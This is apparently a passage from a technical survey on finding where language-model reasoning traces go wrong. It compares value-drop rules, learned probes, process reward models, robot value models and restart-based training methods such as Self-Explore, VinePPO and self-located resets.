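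Averaging five pointer probes gave a small improvement. The combined probe beat the length rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0) or 1.7 points (interval including zero), depending on the weighting. The activations probably contain some information about the step beyond what the length of the trace provides, but the evidence is weak.

### Learned curves that stay high

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a "confidence probe" that predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right. At the end, it scores a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time, compared with 77% to 78% for a classifier that uses simple features of the text.

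This probe's curve hardly moves at the unrecoverable step. For the 8B model, the predicted probability of a correct answer is 3.5 percentage points lower there than at the trace's other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps of similar depth. For the 4B model, the difference from steps of similar depth is 0.2 points and could be due to chance.

For most of these traces, the curve never shows the failure. At the final step, the 8B probe still gave 81% of the traces that had become unrecoverable at least a 50% chance of being right. A learned curve can stay high throughout because it ends with a prediction rather than the actual result, which would bring the curve to zero for a failed trace. The probe's predictions are still well calibrated overall, which is possible because only 17% of the 8B model's solutions were wrong.

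This result depends partly on how the probe is trained. With the 8B model, the confidence probe gave a higher score to a trace that had become unrecoverable than to a near miss 76% of the time. A probe that read the same activations but was trained partly on success rates did so 40% of the time. The two probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause of the difference.

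### What the rollout search and the prefix can show

Subhnil and colleagues also ran a search similar to OmegaPRM's, which checks only some of the prefixes, on success rates they had already collected. The search checked an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace and came within two steps of the unrecoverable step in 80.4% of cases.

This figure is not comparable with the probes' hit rates, because the search uses the same success rates that define the correct step. A search that used all of them would score 100%. The figure measures how much accuracy the search loses by skipping prefixes, not whether fresh rollouts would lead to the same step. In a separate check against more thorough rollouts, agreement was 64% with eight rollouts per prefix and 75% with 16.

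A monitor that runs while the model is still writing has another difficulty, because the running maximum depends on later steps. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.05 because the model never recovers in nine out of ten continuations, while in the tenth it identifies its mistake and the value rises to 0.5. The trace has usually become unrecoverable by this point, but the monitor can't determine from the prefix whether this trace has.

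Subhnil and colleagues prove that in such cases no function of the prefix, however it was trained, gives the exact running maximum. A monitor could still estimate the probability that the trace is lost. The proof does not apply when all continuations lead to the same maximum, and the researchers did not measure how often that happens, so they don't use the proof to explain the probes' poor results. It could not explain the pointer probe's result anyway, because that probe reads the finished trace.

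The researchers mainly blame noisy labels. Of 815 traces that one set of rollouts classified as becoming unrecoverable, a second set classified 84 differently. Even a perfect predictor would therefore often seem to miss, and nobody knows the highest score it could reach.

An indexing problem also made the probes read each step's activations up to 512 tokens too early. For about half the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. A shift of this size is roughly one step, so the two-step allowance should absorb some of it. The researchers did not repeat the tests with corrected positions, and a better probe might still find the step.

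### Comparing the picking rules

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from the rule that turns a curve into a step. In the invented trace about numbers divisible by 4 or 6, the success rate starts at 0.70 and then goes to 0.72, 0.65, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.00. The table compares four rules on this trace and on a second invented one, where eight rollouts per prefix give 0.75 for the bare problem and then 0.375, 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.125 and 0:

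| Rule | First trace | Second trace |
|---|---|---|
| First value below 0.5 | step 4 | step 1 |
| Largest fall | step 4 | step 3 |
| Lowest value (first occurrence) | step 5 | step 4 |
| Running maximum at or below 0.1 | step 5 | step 6 |

None of the rules finds the false claim at step 2 of the first trace. A cutoff of 0.7 would find it but also flag correct steps on harder problems.

In the second trace, every rule picks a different step. The estimate of zero at step 4 must be bad luck, because a prefix with a true value of zero can't lead to a success later. Such zeros are common with few rollouts, and they make the lowest-value rule pick the wrong step. Subhnil and colleagues found that this rule picked the unrecoverable step in only 15.4% of cases at 4B and 12.5% at 8B.

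Other errors in learned curves affect the rules differently. If a model scores every prefix 0.15 too high, the largest fall and the lowest value stay at the same steps. But the first trace's curve then ends at 0.15, so the running maximum is never as low as 0.1 and the running-maximum rule finds no step. If the model instead spreads one large fall over several steps, the largest single fall may be at any of them.

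A cutoff works better on a curve that starts near 1 regardless of the problem's difficulty, such as Gan and colleagues' estimate of whether the reasoning is still sound. Their method scored 9.2% higher on ProcessBench than an ordinary PRM trained in the same setup.

### The steepest decline in robot value models

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest-fall rule on robot value models, which use a video recording and an instruction to estimate how well a task is going. The test covered 35 tasks and used recordings in which annotators had marked the start of a failure.

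Each recording for this test contains a single failure. The rule finds the largest decline in the model's curve, ignoring small rises on the way down, and takes the start of the decline as the start of the failure. It can therefore detect a gradual fall that no single step would reveal. The error is the distance from the annotated start as a percentage of the recording's length:

| Value curve | Average error |
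|---|---|
| Reference curve drawn from the annotations | 0.4% |
| Flora (best model without a demonstration) | 25.5% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4B (best model with one demonstration) | 26.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.7% |
| Random values | 32.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.9% |
| VLAC-2B, without a demonstration (worst model) | 47.7% |
| Constant value | 72.4% |

In a one-minute recording, Flora's average error is about 15 seconds, compared with 19 for random values. Of the 17 models tested without a demonstration, 12 did worse than random values.

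Always guessing the middle of the recording would have beaten every model. This follows from the score of the constant curve. When a curve has no decline, the benchmark assigns the largest possible error, the distance from the start of the failure to the farther end of the recording. If the failure starts at a fraction $x$ of the recording, this error is

$$\max(x,\,1-x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left|x-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

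Its average is 72.4%, so the average distance from the middle is 22.4%. Liu and colleagues compare the models with random, constant and steadily rising curves but not with a fixed guess. A guess that ignores the content is hard to beat here, as with the length rule for reasoning traces.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored a successful recording above a failed one in 90% of comparisons, and its values rose almost perfectly in step with progress in successful recordings, so the models' problem is not a general inability to judge recordings. In one recording, the curve of a model called RoboFAC fell near the start of the failure, but a larger fall during earlier, normal work put the prediction off by 45% of the recording. An average error cannot show how often this happens.

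Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, attribute part of the problem to training. Many robot value models learn from targets that rise steadily over time, so their training includes few examples of falling values. The researchers marked the moments when a human operator began to correct a mistake. They then trained a model to give lower values around those moments than shortly before or after, using 30 annotated recordings for each of four tasks.

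On new recordings, this model gave the state before a mistake a higher value than the state at the correction in 74% of comparisons. Three other methods did so in 9% to 33% of comparisons, although all four tracked ordinary progress well. Direct supervision also helped the process reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels.

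## Restarting or retraining from the located step

A value drop can be useful even when it misses the first invalid step. A failed solution can be restarted from any earlier point where the model still has a fair chance of reaching the right answer. Training averages over thousands of examples, so it can tolerate many wrong locations. But an auditor looking for what is wrong with a particular argument needs the invalid step itself.

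### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that a reward for single steps shouldn't measure correctness at all, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. They rewarded each step partly for its advantage, the change it brings in the probability of success. Their reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = V_t + \alpha\left(V^{\mu}_t - V^{\mu}_{t-1}\right),$$

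where $V$ is the value when the model in training continues the trace, $V^{\mu}$ is the value when a second model continues it, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to progress.

The progress term rewards a good step taken from a poor position. Suppose the latest step of one partial solution lowered its value from 0.60 to 0.55, and the latest step of another raised its value from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that uses value alone ranks the first higher. With the progress term included, if both models have the same values and $\alpha$ is 1, the rewards are 0.50 and 0.70, so the search ranks the second higher.

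The formula needs a second model because the first model's own progress adds no new information in reinforcement learning. The usual update already compares each step with the model's average step, so adding the same comparison again only makes the update larger. A weak model's own progress is also close to zero on hard problems, because the model fails from almost every prefix.

A very strong completer doesn't help either, because it succeeds whether or not the latest step was useful. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong completer's success rate, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question. They therefore tried completers of different strengths, each making $K$ attempts and keeping the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability $V$, at least one of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-V)^K$. If two possible steps have values of 0.20 and 0.40, four attempts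 raise these to 0.59 and 0.87, which widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.28. With 32 attempts, both values exceed 0.999 and the gap almost vanishes. In the search experiments, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

The completer can be weaker than the model it helps. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a 9-billion-parameter completer gave better search results than the larger model did.

Search with the progress reward was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, the progress reward needed about a sixth as much data as training on outcomes alone to reach the same accuracy. Part of this benefit came from failed traces, because the progress reward still encourages the steps that helped, while training on outcomes alone discourages every step.

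Progress rewards can also help a model locate errors. Lee and colleagues trained one PRM on success rates and another on Setlur and colleagues' reward, using the same 80,000 solutions. The second PRM had an average F1 of 36.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for the first. But on the benchmark's MATH problems, the two PRMs were equally good at scoring correct steps above incorrect ones. That test counts every step after the first error as incorrect, so it depends more on scores staying low after the error than on where they first drop.

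The progress labels used 2.38 times as many generated tokens, and the extra rollouts may explain some of the gain. Lee and colleagues' own method performs nearly as well without rollouts. It measures how much a step raises the probability a model assigns to the right answer relative to several wrong ones. Its average F1 was 34.6, and it used 2% of the tokens needed for success rates. In a similar experiment by Xiong and colleagues, however, labels based on change clearly helped only one of four models.

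### Training on a misplaced step

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Explore*, trained models directly on the steps they located. For each failed solution, the model makes four attempts to continue from the end of every step. The first step from which all four fail is the "first pit". Training then discourages this step and encourages a successful continuation from just before it. The table gives the percentage of test problems that DeepSeek-Math solved after three versions of the training:

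| What the training discourages | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| The whole wrong solution | 74.8 | 34.9 |
| The pit and everything after it | 75.9 | 36.8 |
| The pit only | 78.5 | 37.7 |

Sparing the later steps makes sense because they may follow correctly from the error.

As with other rules based on failed rollouts, the pit tends to come too early with few attempts and too late with many.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a Mistral model on pits located with four, eight, 16 and 32 attempts. On MATH, changing the number of attempts moved the average pit from step 1.9 to step 3.1 but made no clear difference to accuracy after training, which stayed between 17.1% and 17.5%. The training always supplies an alternative that worked, and the researchers suggest that a model may do well to avoid a step that rarely leads to success, even a valid one, if it has a better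 alternative.

They also compared locating mistakes by value with locating them by judgment. For the latter, GPT-4 read the failed solutions, named the first wrong step and wrote a correct continuation. After training on these, the Mistral model solved 69.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 68.5% when the step was located using values estimated from the model's own attempts. The difference is nine of 1,319 problems, and it can't be attributed to the location alone because GPT-4 also wrote the continuations.

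### Rollouts against a learned value network

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses a learned value network to decide which steps deserve credit. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) replaced the network with nine rollouts from each step. To see which estimate was better, they compared both with a reference estimate from 256 rollouts per prefix.

The network picked the best of five possible next steps hardly more often than chance for most of the training, while the rollouts picked it reliably. Yet the network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes. Much of that variance probably comes from some problems being harder than others, and a network can learn to predict a problem's difficulty without being able to tell a good next step from a bad one.

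The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The network's accuracy rose to 65% during training, while estimates from nine rollouts were correct 70% to 90% of the time throughout. Nine rollouts can only give multiples of 1/9, so if the true value is 0.5, the nearest estimates are 0.444 and 0.556, and both count as wrong. The rollouts' high accuracy must therefore come mostly from prefixes where success or failure was nearly certain. Kazemnejad and colleagues did find that most steps barely change the chance of success.

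Training with rollouts matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and in two-thirds of the time for one with 7 billion. Nine rollouts per step gave the best results, but training worked with as few as one. With one rollout, every estimate is 0 or 1, so the drops in a single trace would be useless for finding the mistake. Training can still use them because the estimates are right on average and their errors cancel over many updates.

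### Restarting where the model finds its own error

A restart doesn't need a value estimate if the model can find the error by reading its own trace. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models write solutions one step at a time. When an answer was wrong, they asked the model to name the first wrong step and restarted it from just before that step. Repeating this improved results by 15% to 31%, depending on the model.

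To check the locations, the researchers had three Claude models mark the first wrong step in each trace. Between 36% and 90% of the restarts began at or before the marked step, so the prefix they kept contained no error. These restarts succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarts that kept the error. A restart that begins too early repeats some sound work but can still succeed, so it doesn't need the error's exact location. But the ratio may overstate the effect of the location, because models probably find their errors more often on problems they understand better.

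The procedure also depends on knowing that the answer is wrong. When the models had to judge this themselves, they corrected 10.8% of the wrong solutions and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, a model that is right more than about 73% of the time would lose more right answers than it gained.

### Training on the restarts

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues then used such restarts for training in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026). After a failed attempt, the model names the step where its reasoning first went wrong and writes four new continuations from just before it. Training reinforces the continuations that succeed and changes nothing in the part before the restart. The researchers compared this with restarts from a random step and with GRPO, a standard method in which every attempt starts from the beginning.

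They checked the locations on programming problems, using an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. About half of its choices were at or before the step that Claude Opus 4.5 marked. Random choices could do about as well, since the traces averaged about 17 steps, and 53% of random choices among 17 steps would be at or before an error in step 9. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of the restarts that left out the error and in 16.3% of those that kept it.

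In the main experiment, two models trained on 400 competition mathematics problems and then took ten tests. Self-located restarts gave the best result on seven tests for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and on six for the OLMo model. The table shows the Qwen model's percentage scores on four of the tests:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Random restarts | Self-located restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
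| Competition mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| StrategyQA (questions needing several facts) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |

No method improved the Qwen model on the kind of problem it had trained on. On CommonsenseQA and physics, random restarts produced most of the gain. The physics scores for both kinds of restart had standard deviations of about 12 points over three runs, so it is uncertain whether choosing the step helped there.

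The programming problems give better evidence that the location matters. Self-located restarts reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast as GRPO, while random restarts did no better than GRPO. A training run with self-located restarts took about 1.5 times as long as one with GRPO, partly because the new continuations can't start until the model has chosen a step.

Samanta and colleagues note that a PRM could locate the mistake instead, but they did not test this. Asking a model to judge which step is wrong takes much less compute than running rollouts. The OLMo model usually answered with only a step number, about nine tokens, while a value curve for a 17-step trace takes 144 rollouts at eight per prefix.

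The mathematical analysis defines the best restart points by value, calling a point "improvable" if some next step would raise the value by at least a set amount. If one point in ten is improvable, restarting only at those points reduces the number of samples needed for the method's guarantee to a hundredth and makes the guaranteed improvement per round five times as large.

The step where training can improve the model most is not always the one before the largest drop in value. In the earlier example of a false claim about multiples of 24, if the model rarely makes the claim, making it lowers the value by 0.855, while the correct claim would raise it by only 0.045. If the model makes the false claim habitually, the claim lowers the value by only 0.045, while the correct one would raise it by 0.855. Training can therefore improve the model more by correcting the habitual error, even though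 that error barely shows on the value curve.

### Where failed traces first go wrong

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics problems. They split each trace at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro label the segments, and people checked the labels. A segment counted as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented a correct answer.

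More than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the traces had exactly one invalid segment. The errors seem early partly because failed traces run so long. An error in segment 20 is halfway through a solution of 40 segments but a fifth of the way through one of 100.

Subhnil and colleagues, by contrast, found that traces usually became unrecoverable late. The two studies used different models and problems, but their results are compatible, because a model that makes an early error can still have some chance of correcting it much later.

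Zhu and colleagues also restarted failed traces from the last valid segment. In just over 20% of them, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer. In the rest, every continuation failed even though the prefix was still valid. The measured success rate in those traces was already zero before the invalid segment, so no value drop could have marked the error.

A corrected step might help in such cases, where restarting just before the error doesn't. In *InT* (2026), a model compares its failed trace with a reference solution, finds its first incorrect step and writes a replacement. On a set of hard problems, rollouts that continued from the replacement succeeded more often than ordinary rollouts or rollouts that began with a hint. They also did better than rollouts that continued from replacements written without the reference solution.

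The model's uncertainty may also help to locate errors. Zhu and colleagues measured it by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. On average, entropy rose sharply where an invalid segment began. When entropy rises this way at the start of a new segment, their method, GUARD, generates three short continuations, one normal, one beginning with "Wait," and one beginning with "Let me reconsider:". The model then continues from the one with the lowest average entropy.

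Using entropy to locate an error requires neither a known answer nor full rollouts. But an average rise in entropy at errors doesn't show that entropy can identify the error in a single trace, since valid segments can be uncertain too. A model may also show no uncertainty when it makes a habitual error.

### Finding the invalid step for an auditor

Auditors can't rely on errors cancelling out, and a sound prefix that ends well before the mistake is of little use to them. Even strong judges sometimes disagree on the step. The three Claude models that Samanta and colleagues used to check restarts chose the same step in 68% of traces and were within one step of each other in 79%. Agreement within one step may be enough for a person who reads the surrounding text. But models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

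These judges also had an advantage, because every trace they examined had a wrong answer. An auditor often doesn't know whether there is an error. When the eight models checked their own solutions, they flagged 75.7% of the wrong ones but also 25.1% of the right ones. At those rates, if one solution in ten is wrong, only a quarter of the flagged solutions have wrong answers. Asking for the first wrong step in the other three-quarters could lead the auditor to a correct step.
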